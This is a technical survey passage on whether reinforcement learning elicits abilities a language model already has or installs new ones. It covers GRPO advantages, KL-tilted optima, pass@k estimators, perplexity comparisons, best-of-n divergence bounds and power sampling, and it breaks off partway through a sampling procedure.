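# Experiments that test whether reinforcement learning elicits what a language model already had or installs something new

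## What do elicitation and installation mean, and what must a test measure?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, and much of the models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from it. Researchers disagree about what RL adds. It may make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which is called elicitation, or it may give the model behaviour it could not produce before, which is called installation (also "capability creation" or "capability expansion").

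A higher benchmark score doesn't show whether RL elicited an ability or installed a new one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose score rises from 30% to 60%. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now consistently solve problems it used to solve occasionally. The difference matters because if RL mostly elicits, earlier training limits what a model can do, and better RL methods only make it more reliable. Testers could then also find out in advance what RL will bring out by sampling the model enough times before RL.

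### From pretraining to RL

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a base model. Given a mathematics problem, a base model may continue with a correct solution, a wrong one, or another problem. Developers often then train the model on examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning. RL can begin before or after instruction tuning. The starting model is the exact checkpoint (saved set of parameters) that an RL run begins from, and the RL model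 is the checkpoint it produces.

During the run, the model writes complete outputs, called rollouts, and each rollout receives a single number, the reward. Most experiments on reasoning use a verifiable reward, which a program computes from the output. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise; for code, the program has to pass its tests. Nobody shows the model a correct solution. It only gets scores on text it wrote itself, which is why many researchers suspect that RL can only elicit what the model already had.

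Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning such rewards into changes of the parameters. It draws a group of G rollouts for each prompt and judges each rollout against the rest of its group. The central quantity, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, set it out, is the advantage of rollout i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

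The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight are correct, and in both cases the model learns nothing from the rewards.

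How often this happens depends on p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the number of successes in a group of G rollouts as a binomial variable, so a group contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With groups of eight, about 0.8% of groups are mixed when p is 0.001, and about one in 125 million when p is one in a billion.

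### What the reward does to the starting probabilities

The suspicion that RL only elicits has a precise form. Many RL methods reward good outputs while penalising the model for drifting away from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the objective for a given prompt as

maximise over q: (expected reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

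Here p₀ is the starting model's distribution over outputs, q is the new distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(q ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part. The objective has an exact solution:

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward of output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we call this distribution q′, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q′). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q′, so q′ is the optimum.

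With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else, the optimum multiplies the correct answer's weight by exp(10), about 22,000, before normalisation. If the answer's starting probability was 0.1%, it rises to about 96%. If it was one in a billion, it rises to about 0.002%, which is still too rare to see in practice. If it was zero, it stays at zero. The correct answer ends with half of the probability if it started at about one in 22,000.

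Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, describe a further consequence when rewards are 0 or 1. At the optimum, the probabilities of all correct outputs to a prompt rise by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. As the penalty approaches zero, the optimum becomes the starting distribution with the wrong outputs removed. On this idealised account, RL filters the starting model's outputs, and this filtering should produce a large jump in the score.

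### Why the formula does not settle the question

The only absolute barrier in the formula is a starting probability of zero, and language models do not assign one, because their last step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability. Every finite string therefore has a positive probability too, including a correct proof of any theorem, even in the weakest base model. Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce the right reasoning, given an astronomically large number of samples. If "the model could already do it" means only that the probability is above zero, then every gain is elicitation by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Zhai and colleagues' formal definition of capability expansion has this flaw, because it requires a problem that the starting model cannot solve however often it samples. Their measurements use a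 different and more useful criterion, which is whether the model solves the problem within 64 attempts.

The barrier below the break-even point is gradual, and its position depends on β. At β = 0.04 the factor is exp(25), about 72 billion, and the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer rises to nearly 99%. Yue and colleagues dropped the KL term when they compared RL algorithms, and some widely used training recipes also omit it.

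More important, real training does not compute this optimum. The formula treats the probability of each output as independently adjustable, but a network's outputs share parameters, so a change that favours one output alters the probability of many others. Yu and colleagues work out the size of this effect. To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probability of an unsampled output u by the learning rate times the sum, over the sampled rollouts, of each rollout's advantage multiplied by the overlap between its gradient and that of u. The probability of u can therefore rise without u ever having been sampled, if the parameter changes that favour the successful rollouts also favour u. This can happen whether or not u is correct, because no term in the sum depends on u's correctness.

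Training can also make rare correct solutions rarer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a correct solution whose probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts per prompt, will probably not be sampled and so will get no gradient. It then loses probability as the sampled solutions gain it. This argument holds when each solution has its own parameter, but the effects of shared parameters can outweigh this loss. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a given run.

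Training also goes in rounds, and each round samples from the current model. Training on easier prompts can raise an output's probability from one in a million at the start to one in a thousand halfway through, and from then on the output is sampled often enough to earn reward directly. The formula compares only the start and end of training, so it doesn't account for these intermediate changes.

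### Effective support

A usable criterion must be based on whether sampling can find a behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour is possible. A model's effective support is the set of behaviours it produces often enough to be found within a stated number of samples. Elicitation is training that makes a behaviour more frequent when the starting model could already produce it within that number of samples. Installation is training after which the model produces a behaviour that the starting model could not produce within that number. Li and Liu make the same distinction using what they call accessible support.

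Wu and colleagues make the idea measurable. If a single sample succeeds with probability s, then n independent samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. A solution with s = 0.001 appears in 64 samples about 6% of the time, in 1,024 samples about 64% of the time, and in 8,192 samples almost always. Whether a model counts as having a behaviour can therefore depend on the number of samples. On a puzzle task called "dice", Wu and colleagues' starting model solved none of the questions with four samples per question, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192.

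Failure to find a solution sets only an upper limit on its probability, s. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, s is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. Under the tilting formula with β = 0.1, reweighting alone would raise an answer with that starting probability to about 89%. Thousands of failures are therefore compatible with pure elicitation in the formula's sense, and a claim of installation is always relative to the number of samples drawn.

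Besides the number of samples, the budget includes the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues sample with a top-p of 0.95, so at each step the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set will never appear, no matter how many samples are drawn, even though the model gives it a positive probability. For models that use tools, Zhai and colleagues add the number of rounds of interaction to the budget. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director takes one search to identify the director and another to look up that person, so an agent allowed only one search has to guess the nationality on every attempt.

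The choice of prompts also matters. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained a small Gemma model on two string operations and then tested it on problems that combine them. The model failed all 150 test problems with 64 samples on each, but after RL it solved 48% of such problems on the first try. According to the training logs, the starting model had solved 6 of 2,000 prompts used for RL at least once in 64 samples, and those rare successes were enough to start the learning. A tester who sampled the model only on the test problems would have concluded that RL installed the ability from nothing.

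### Four regimes

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes in the range between behaviour that a model shows every time and behaviour that it would never show.

Well-covered behaviour is what the starting model already produces under ordinary sampling, such as following an instruction or keeping to a format. Training stabilises this behaviour, and whether it uses rewards or examples makes little difference.

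Rare tails are complete solutions that a model seldom produces in a single attempt but does produce with repeated sampling. Li and Liu consider this regime the easiest to mistake for creation, because the score can jump once the reward outweighs the low starting probability. The worked example with 0.001 falls in this regime.

Behaviour behind barriers requires a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose that a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. A complete proof then comes up about once in ten billion attempts, so a reward for a correct final answer is almost never given. If a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, about a hundred attempts at single steps suffice on average. Li and Liu therefore credit gains in such behaviour to whatever changed how the model generates its attempts, whether that was search that keeps partial results, rewards for intermediate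 steps, or tools.

Unsupported behaviour is the limiting case in which the starting model gives the target behaviour zero probability, so neither rewards nor the model's own samples give training anything to build on. No behaviour strictly fits this definition, for the reason already given. The category has members only in the looser sense that Li and Liu also use, which covers behaviour out of reach for the present model, budget and training process.

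Some theory supports the step from tails to barriers. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified model in which only the last, linear layer learns. If the starting model gives the correct response probability α, the number of scored rollouts needed for training grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the starting model does no better than random tokens, that number may grow exponentially with the length of the response. Rewarding each correct token removes the exponential dependence. These are worst-case results, and freezing the lower layers leaves out much of the sharing between outputs that lets a real network generalise. The results therefore show where to expect difficulty, but they cannot prove that a given run must fail.

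Li and Liu give no numerical threshold between a tail and a barrier, and they say that accessible support has no unique estimator. An experimenter has to set a budget and report it.

### Pass@k and the recovery rate

The usual measure of what a model can do within a budget is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy; at large k it shows how many problems are within reach at all. Drawing just k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Yue and colleagues, who found that starting models overtake their RL models at large k, use an estimator from earlier work on code generation. One draws n samples, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

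pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. With 16 samples, 1 of them correct, and k = 4, it is 1,365/1,820 = 0.75, so pass@4 is 0.25. The more obvious calculation, 1 − (15/16)⁴, gives 0.23; it is too low on average, and the estimator above is unbiased. The result for a benchmark is the mean over its problems.

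An average score can stay the same even when training changes which questions a model solves. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, the starting model and the RL model each solved 12 questions of a language test, but only 10 were the same. The RL model had gained two questions and lost two. A test for installation should therefore compare the models question by question. It should also check how the models reached their answers, because with many attempts per question (large k), a model can get a short numerical answer right by luck.

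Many experiments take a different route and try to reproduce the gain without RL, by a better prompt, for instance, or a way of selecting among samples. The recovery rate expresses how far they succeed:

recovery rate = (score with the method − score of the starting model) / (score of the RL model − score of the starting model)

If the starting model scores 30%, the RL model 70%, and the starting model with a new prompt 60%, the prompt recovers 0.75 of the gain. The rate means little when the RL gain is small, because the denominator is then mostly noise. A rate of 1 does not prove that the method and RL work in the same way, or even that they solve the same problems. The comparison is fair only if the method brings in no outside knowledge. A prompt that contains a worked solution, or a selector with access to the right answers, supplies part of the skill.

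### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations for the experiments in the following sections.

| Measurement | If RL elicits | If RL installs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the RL model's outputs under the starting model | About as high as for the starting model's own outputs | Clearly lower |
| Repeated sampling from the starting model | Catches up with the RL model at a feasible k | Leaves a gap that persists or widens as k grows |
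| A prompt, or a few tokens from the RL model | Recovers most of the gain | Recovers little |
| RL on tasks with no initial success | The score stays at zero | The score rises |
| Control over what the model learned earlier | Gains only where whole solutions were within reach | Gains also where only the component skills were |
| Size of the update | A very small one is enough | The gain needs a larger one |
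| Internal representations | The same features, in different use | Features with no counterpart in the starting model |

A single run can both elicit and install, on different problems or at different stages, so a mixed pattern doesn't mean that a test has failed. The rows also differ in strength. A small update, for example, fits elicitation well but could in principle encode a short new procedure. Qu develops the row on earlier learning furthest, distinguishing three states of a model on a task: it can already reach whole solutions, it has only the component skills, or it has neither.

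All these predictions are relative to a starting model, and the literature uses "base model" loosely. Yue and colleagues started their mathematics runs from pretrained models but their code runs from models that had already had further training. The choice of starting model can decide the result. Qu put two small Qwen models through the same preparation as the Gemma model and then the same RL. After the preparation, all three had mastered the single operations and scored zero on the test combinations, but neither Qwen model improved with RL. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which a wrong procedure still earns the reward half of the time. Whether the model ends up with the right procedure or the wrong one after RL depends on how probable the right one was at the start.

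Wu and colleagues' main "base model" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with large-scale RL. Even if a later RL run only elicits abilities the small model already had, the earlier RL may have installed those abilities in DeepSeek-R1.

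## Were the RL model's answers already likely under the starting model?

A language model can compute how probable each token of an answer is, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, even if it did not write the answer. Scoring the RL model's answers with the starting model is therefore a direct test of elicitation. If RL only made existing behaviour more frequent, the starting model should give those answers about the same probability as its own.

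The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to a problem from the RL model and several from the starting model, with the same prompt.
2. Feed every answer to the starting model and record the probability of each token. One pass through the network scores a whole answer, so this costs far less than waiting for the starting model to produce the same text by chance.
3. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over each answer.
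4. Compare the averages for the RL model's answers with those for the starting model's answers.

Most experimenters report the average as a perplexity. For a model m, a prompt x and an answer Y with T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

PPL_m(Y | x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log P_m(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token had probability 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. A perplexity of 1.3 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.77. The minimum is 1, when every token has probability 1.

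### What the measurements found

Yue and colleagues ran this test on two problems drawn at random from AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. For each problem, they sampled 16 responses from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from an RL model that other researchers had trained from it with GRPO. They also collected eight responses from o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, as an outside reference. The RL responses' perplexities under the base model closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the RL model was writing the kind of text that the base model predicts best. Yue and colleagues took this, together with their results from repeated sampling, as evidence that all the RL model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

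The pattern also appears on a larger set of problems, which matters because two problems are little evidence. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) plotted the length-averaged log-likelihoods, under the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, of responses to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The GRPO-trained model's responses clustered tightly at the highest likelihoods, while the base model's were more spread out. This clustering accompanied a large gain in accuracy on these problems, from 49.6% to 78.5%.

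Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured the perplexity of the base model's outputs under checkpoints from GRPO training, and of the checkpoints' outputs under the base model. As training went on, the checkpoints' outputs became more predictable under the base model, while the base model's outputs became less predictable under the checkpoints. The perplexity of the base model's correct outputs also rose, and was even higher than that of its outputs as a whole. Training favoured the answers that were probable from the start, and other correct answers lost probability along with the wrong ones, whereas the idealised filter raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor. Nguyen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so a pull back towards the starting model cannot explain this. They attribute it to sampling, because frequent outputs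 appear in more rollouts and so receive more updates.

They also compared the problems on which accuracy rose most with those on which it fell most, taking 64 of each from MATH500 and three of each from the AIME sets. Under the base model, the correct answers already had low perplexity on the problems where accuracy rose and high perplexity on those where it fell. We would expect this if RL elicits what the model already had, although three problems per group are too few for the AIME comparison to be strong evidence.

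Some RL methods try to push the model away from its most probable outputs. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) changes the KL penalty so that it pulls the model towards a reweighted version of the starting distribution. The best variant gives extra weight to texts containing points where the model is uncertain about the next token. For two AIME geometry problems, Lee and colleagues drew 64 responses from each of five models and measured their perplexity under the starting model. All the SAGE variants produced more high-perplexity responses than ordinary GRPO did, which they interpret as rare lines of reasoning that ordinary RL would have suppressed.

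The tail is weak evidence for that, because it includes wrong answers as well as correct ones and also appeared with a variant that reweights the starting distribution with random noise. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, was 71.4% for GRPO, 72.2% for the random variant and 72.9% for the uncertainty-based one. On single benchmarks, these scores varied by up to about three points between random seeds. Lee and colleagues observe that high surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, mostly reflects unusual numbers and phrasing rather than a different structure of reasoning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so the same objection applies to their tail.

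### The probability of one text and the probability of a solution

Yue and colleagues infer from low perplexity that the RL model's responses are "highly likely to be generated by the base model". Taken literally, this is false for almost any long text. A 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.3 has a probability of 1.3⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹⁴. The starting model will almost certainly never produce that exact answer, and it will almost certainly never repeat most of its own long answers either.

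What matters is s, the chance that a single sample succeeds, which is the total probability of all correct answers under the starting model:

s = Σ p₀(y), summed over every correct answer y

Perplexity does not determine s, because it does not depend on how many correct answers there are. Suppose every correct answer to a problem has probability 10⁻¹¹⁴ under the starting model. If there are 10¹¹³ of them, differing in wording, order and notation, the model succeeds on one attempt in ten; if there are 10¹⁰⁴, it succeeds on one in ten billion. The RL model's answers would have a perplexity of 1.3 in both cases, but sampling from the starting model would find a solution within a few dozen attempts in the first case and practically never in the second.

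The same arithmetic is a problem for definitions of support that set a probability threshold for single texts. Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as supported if its probability exceeds some ε, and illustrate this with ε = 10⁻⁴ in a toy problem with two possible answers. A 1,000-token answer at perplexity 1.3 falls far below such a threshold. For real solutions, the threshold has to apply to a group of texts, such as all those that reach the right answer by the same method.

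### What an average hides

A text of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9 under the starting model, has a perplexity of 1/0.9, or 1.11. Suppose one token is replaced with another whose probability is one in a million, perhaps the first word of an argument that the starting model almost never makes. The average negative log-probability rises from 0.105 to 0.119, and the perplexity from 1.11 to 1.13. The starting model is now about 900,000 times less likely to write the text, but no histogram of 16 responses would show the difference. In a text of 8,000 tokens, the same replacement raises the perplexity only from 1.111 to 1.113.

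The test is therefore likely to miss an ability that depends on one rare step. The lowest token probability in each answer would expose such a step, and experimenters can report it without extra computation because they have already computed every token's probability. A low value would still need interpretation, since the rare token may only be an unusual synonym.

A related check is whether top-p sampling from the starting model allows every token of an RL answer. If it excludes any token, sampling this way can't produce that exact text, but it may still produce the same solution in different words.

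Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of base and RL models token by token on MATH500. For each problem, they generated a response with the base model, always taking its most likely token, and recorded the RL model's most likely token at every position. The two models' top tokens differed at about 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL model's top token ranked slightly below second among the base model's candidates on average, and it was almost always in the top five. Akgül and colleagues say this explains the low perplexities that Yue and colleagues found.

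This is better evidence for elicitation than an average, but it leaves gaps. The RL model's choice fell outside the top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, depending on the pair. The highest rate is about one token in 800, enough to put one such token into many long answers. The comparison also uses texts that the base model wrote, so it doesn't cover contexts that arise only after the RL model has chosen a different token.

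The third gap arises because token probabilities multiply. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on 20 choices to which the starting model gives a probability of 0.2 each, and every other token has probability 0.95. Each of the 20 choices is plausible, and the solution's perplexity is only about 1.09, but the chance of making all 20 is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 10¹⁴. If no other combination of choices solves the problem, sampling will almost never find the solution, even though every token in it is unremarkable. Real problems usually allow some other combinations, and how many they allow is again a question about s.

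### Temperature, length, repetition and style

Several factors unrelated to what the RL model learned can lower the perplexity of its answers. The first is the sampling temperature. Suppose every token is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Text sampled at temperature 1 has an expected perplexity of about 1.65. At temperature 0.6, the sampler picks the likelier option 91% of the time, and the perplexity, still computed with the original probabilities, falls to about 1.42. If an experimenter samples the two models at different temperatures, the test partly measures that difference.

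Using equal temperatures does not entirely remove the problem, because RL itself concentrates a model's choices. Yue and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the outputs, which is high when the next-token probabilities are spread out. On the contest set AMC23, their RL model had an entropy of 0.22 at temperature 0.6. They had to raise its temperature to 0.9 to bring its entropy to 0.47, roughly the base model's level at 0.6. They then compared how many problems the models solve at this matched entropy. The perplexity test should likewise report results at both equal temperature and equal entropy. If the RL answers fall in the low-perplexity region only at equal temperature, the result shows that RL concentrated the model's choices, but not where its solutions came from.

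Length matters because perplexity is an average per token. The later parts of a solution often repeat numbers and expressions from earlier ones, which makes them easier to predict, so a longer answer can have a lower perplexity while being far less probable as a whole. At a perplexity of 1.3, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers the probability of the text from 10⁻¹¹⁴ to 10⁻²²⁸. The difference in length was small in Karan and Du's experiment, where answers averaged 600 tokens for the base model and 671 after GRPO. It was much larger in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 3,248 tokens on 120 AIME problems and its RL model averaged 6,504. Comparing answers of similar length, or only the first few hundred tokens of each, reduces the effect of length.

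Repetition is the extreme case, because a model stuck in a loop writes tokens that are almost certain given the earlier repetitions. If a 1,000-token answer with perplexity 1.3 is followed by 1,000 tokens of looping text, each with probability 0.99, the perplexity of the whole response drops to about 1.15, although the added text is worthless. Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling, a method that favours texts with a high overall probability. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and accuracy did not consistently improve. Experimenters should therefore score looping and unfinished answers separately.

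Perplexity also changes with style. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) proposes training a model to judge solutions before it learns to write them. Like Yue and colleagues, the paper scores outputs under the starting model, but it treats changes in perplexity as a measure of shifts in linguistic style. Both readings are possible, and RL does change style. The RL model that Zhang and colleagues studied nearly always opened with the same few words, beginning with "Alright", and used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

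Nguyen and colleagues describe a larger shift. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems in words and others by writing Python code, and during RL the code solutions almost disappeared. This happened even on Minerva, a benchmark where code had initially been more accurate than words. Such a switch changes the perplexity distribution even if the model gets no better or worse at either style.

### Better comparisons

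A fair test compares the RL model's answers with the starting model's correct answers to the same problem. Most published comparisons instead use all the starting model's answers, right and wrong together, which is misleading if correct answers tend to be more likely than incorrect ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the gap between the average log-likelihood of a model's correct answers and that of its incorrect ones. Where this gap is positive, any model that is right more often will tend to produce answers with lower perplexity, simply because more of them are correct. When the comparison is limited to the starting model's correct answers, the two distributions should match if RL acts as a filter. If the RL model's answers have lower perplexity, RL has also narrowed the choice among correct answers, as in the runs of Nguyen and colleagues. Higher perplexity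 would point to a change of style or to new reasoning.

This comparison needs problems that the starting model sometimes solves, but RL is most likely to have installed something new where only the RL model solves the problem. Neither of the two problems that Yue and colleagues scored could have been of this kind, because their base model, given enough samples, solved every AIME24 problem that the RL model solved. An experimenter looking for new abilities should choose problems that only the RL model solves, instead of choosing at random, and score its correct answers token by token under the starting model.

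A null result is also weak evidence unless the test can detect new reasoning. A distilled model, which learns by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, can serve as a positive control. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of samples they tried, and they concluded that distillation had introduced new reasoning patterns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B should therefore assign the distilled model's answers unusually low probability. If it doesn't, the test isn't sensitive enough to rule out that RL installed something new. Low probabilities could also reflect the stronger model's style, and scoring paraphrases of the base model's own correct solutions would show how much style alone contributes.

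Finally, the experimenter can sum the per-token differences over each answer instead of averaging them. This estimates the KL divergence of the RL model's whole answers from the starting model's. If RL only filtered out incorrect answers, it would multiply the probability of each correct answer by 1/s, where s is the starting model's success rate, and the divergence would be log(1/s) regardless of answer length. For a success rate of 1%, that is 4.6 nats. An average difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. Filtering would then account for less than a tenth of the change, and the rest would have to come from a narrower choice among correct answers, a different style or new reasoning.

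*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) separates uniform sharpening from the other changes RL makes to a model that chooses among moves. It raises the starting model's move probabilities to a power, rescales them to sum to one, and finds the power that brings them closest to the RL model's probabilities. The remaining divergence is the part of the change that uniform sharpening does not explain. The best-fitting power tended to rise during RL but varied widely between samples, so a single degree of sharpening does not describe the whole change.

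Computing the benchmark log(1/s) requires an estimate of s, the starting model's success rate. The experimenter has to sample from the starting model and count how often it succeeds, because s can't be estimated by scoring the RL model's answers.

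## Can repeated sampling from the starting model match the RL gain?

Three kinds of sampling experiment appear in the literature, and their results do not mean the same thing.

A pass@k comparison uses an answer key or test suite to recognise correct outputs, so a high pass@k shows only that solutions exist among the samples. Best-of-n also draws many outputs, but a selector, such as a separate model that scores answers, picks one to return. The result therefore depends on the selector as well as the starting model. Power sampling returns a single output without using an answer key or a reward. It spends extra computation to find text that has a high probability under the starting model.

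The starting model's scores with best-of-n and power sampling can be compared with the RL model's accuracy on a single attempt. Its pass@k score can be compared fairly only with the RL model's pass@k at the same k.

### Coverage at large k

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k for base models and for RL models that other groups had trained from them. Their main mathematics runs used Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME24. They drew 1,024 outputs per problem on AMC23 and AIME24 and 128 on most of the other benchmarks, and gave the models no worked examples. The RL models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds and then overtook the RL models. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

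AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes guessed without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model for four of six. The AIME numbers are small, but lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' coverage. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where passing every test by luck is much less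 likely.

It did not appear in all of their data, however. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. On 821 held-out problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the RL models' ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, with three of the six slightly ahead. On MATH500, all six RL models scored above the base model's 96.2%, though there was little room left to improve. With longer training, the GRPO model's pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450. The safer conclusion is that none of these runs noticeably extended coverage and that prolonged training reduced it.

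The RL models solved fewer problems in total than their starting models, and few that the starting models had missed. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 problems and its RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a starting model solved 23 and its RL model solved 20. The starting model had missed one of those 20, but that difference may be chance.

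In the Omni-MATH runs, RL also fell short of a perfect filter, eliciting only part of what the base model could already solve. The base model solved 67.2% of the training set within 256 attempts, so a perfect filter would solve 67.2% on the first attempt. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on the training set from 9.9% to 42.5% in 450 steps.

In the same study, pass@k curves showed that the distilled model's coverage had expanded, so they should also have shown an expansion from RL if there had been one of similar size.

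### Best-of-n and its distance from the starting model

With a perfect selector, the success rate of best-of-n equals pass@n, but real selectors make mistakes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that the outcome then depends on whether correct or incorrect outputs dominate among the highest scores. If 1% of a model's outputs are wrong but receive the selector's top score, ten samples include such an output about 10% of the time, and 256 samples about 92% of the time. Drawing more samples then makes the final answer more likely to be wrong. If best-of-n fails to match the RL model, the cause may therefore be the selector, even if the starting model writes plenty of correct solutions.

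Best-of-n is also useful as a measure of distance, because we can calculate how far it moves the output distribution. For a given output, let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower. An output becomes the best of n if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and it can be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the output's starting probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

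KL(best-of-n ‖ p₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n

if no two outputs have the same score. With ties, the divergence is at most this large. The bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 nats for n = 256.

An experimenter can compare these values with the KL divergence between the RL model and the starting model, summed over whole outputs. If best-of-16 reaches the RL model's accuracy, a shift of at most 1.84 nats is enough for that accuracy. Best-of-n would need an n of about 10²² to shift 50 nats, the figure in the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer. Much of a shift that large may be style, so a KL divergence above the best-of-n value does not prove that RL installed anything.

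A low divergence is more informative. If the RL model solves a problem 80% of the time and its divergence from the starting model on that prompt is only 1.84 nats, the starting model must have solved the problem at least 5% of the time. Raising a smaller success rate to 80% would require a divergence of more than 1.84 nats. For a single prompt, this comes close to proving elicitation.

### Power sampling

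Karan and Du asked whether a base model could match GRPO with one output per question and no selector. If RL sharpens the starting distribution, they reasoned, one should be able to write down a sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. They chose the power distribution

π(x) = p₀(x)^α / Z, with α > 1

where x is a complete output and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With α = 4, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Correctness does not enter the formula, so the method helps only where correct outputs tend to be more probable than incorrect ones.

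Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, without regard to what can follow, so it differs from sampling from the power distribution, though the two look similar. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with texts of two tokens, each either a or b. The text ab has weight 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has zero. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter.) At the first token, b has a total of 0.50 and a has 0.40. Low temperature with α = 2 squares these totals, giving 0.25 and 0.16, so the sampler starts with b 61% of the time. The power distribution squares the weight of each complete text before adding, which gives b 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 and a 0.16, so the sampler starts with a 56% of the time. The power distribution therefore gives more weight than low temperature does to a first token that has one strong continuation rather than several mediocre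 ones.

Nobody can compute Z for real outputs, because it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when only the ratios of its probabilities are known:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, and write a new continuation from there to the end of the block.
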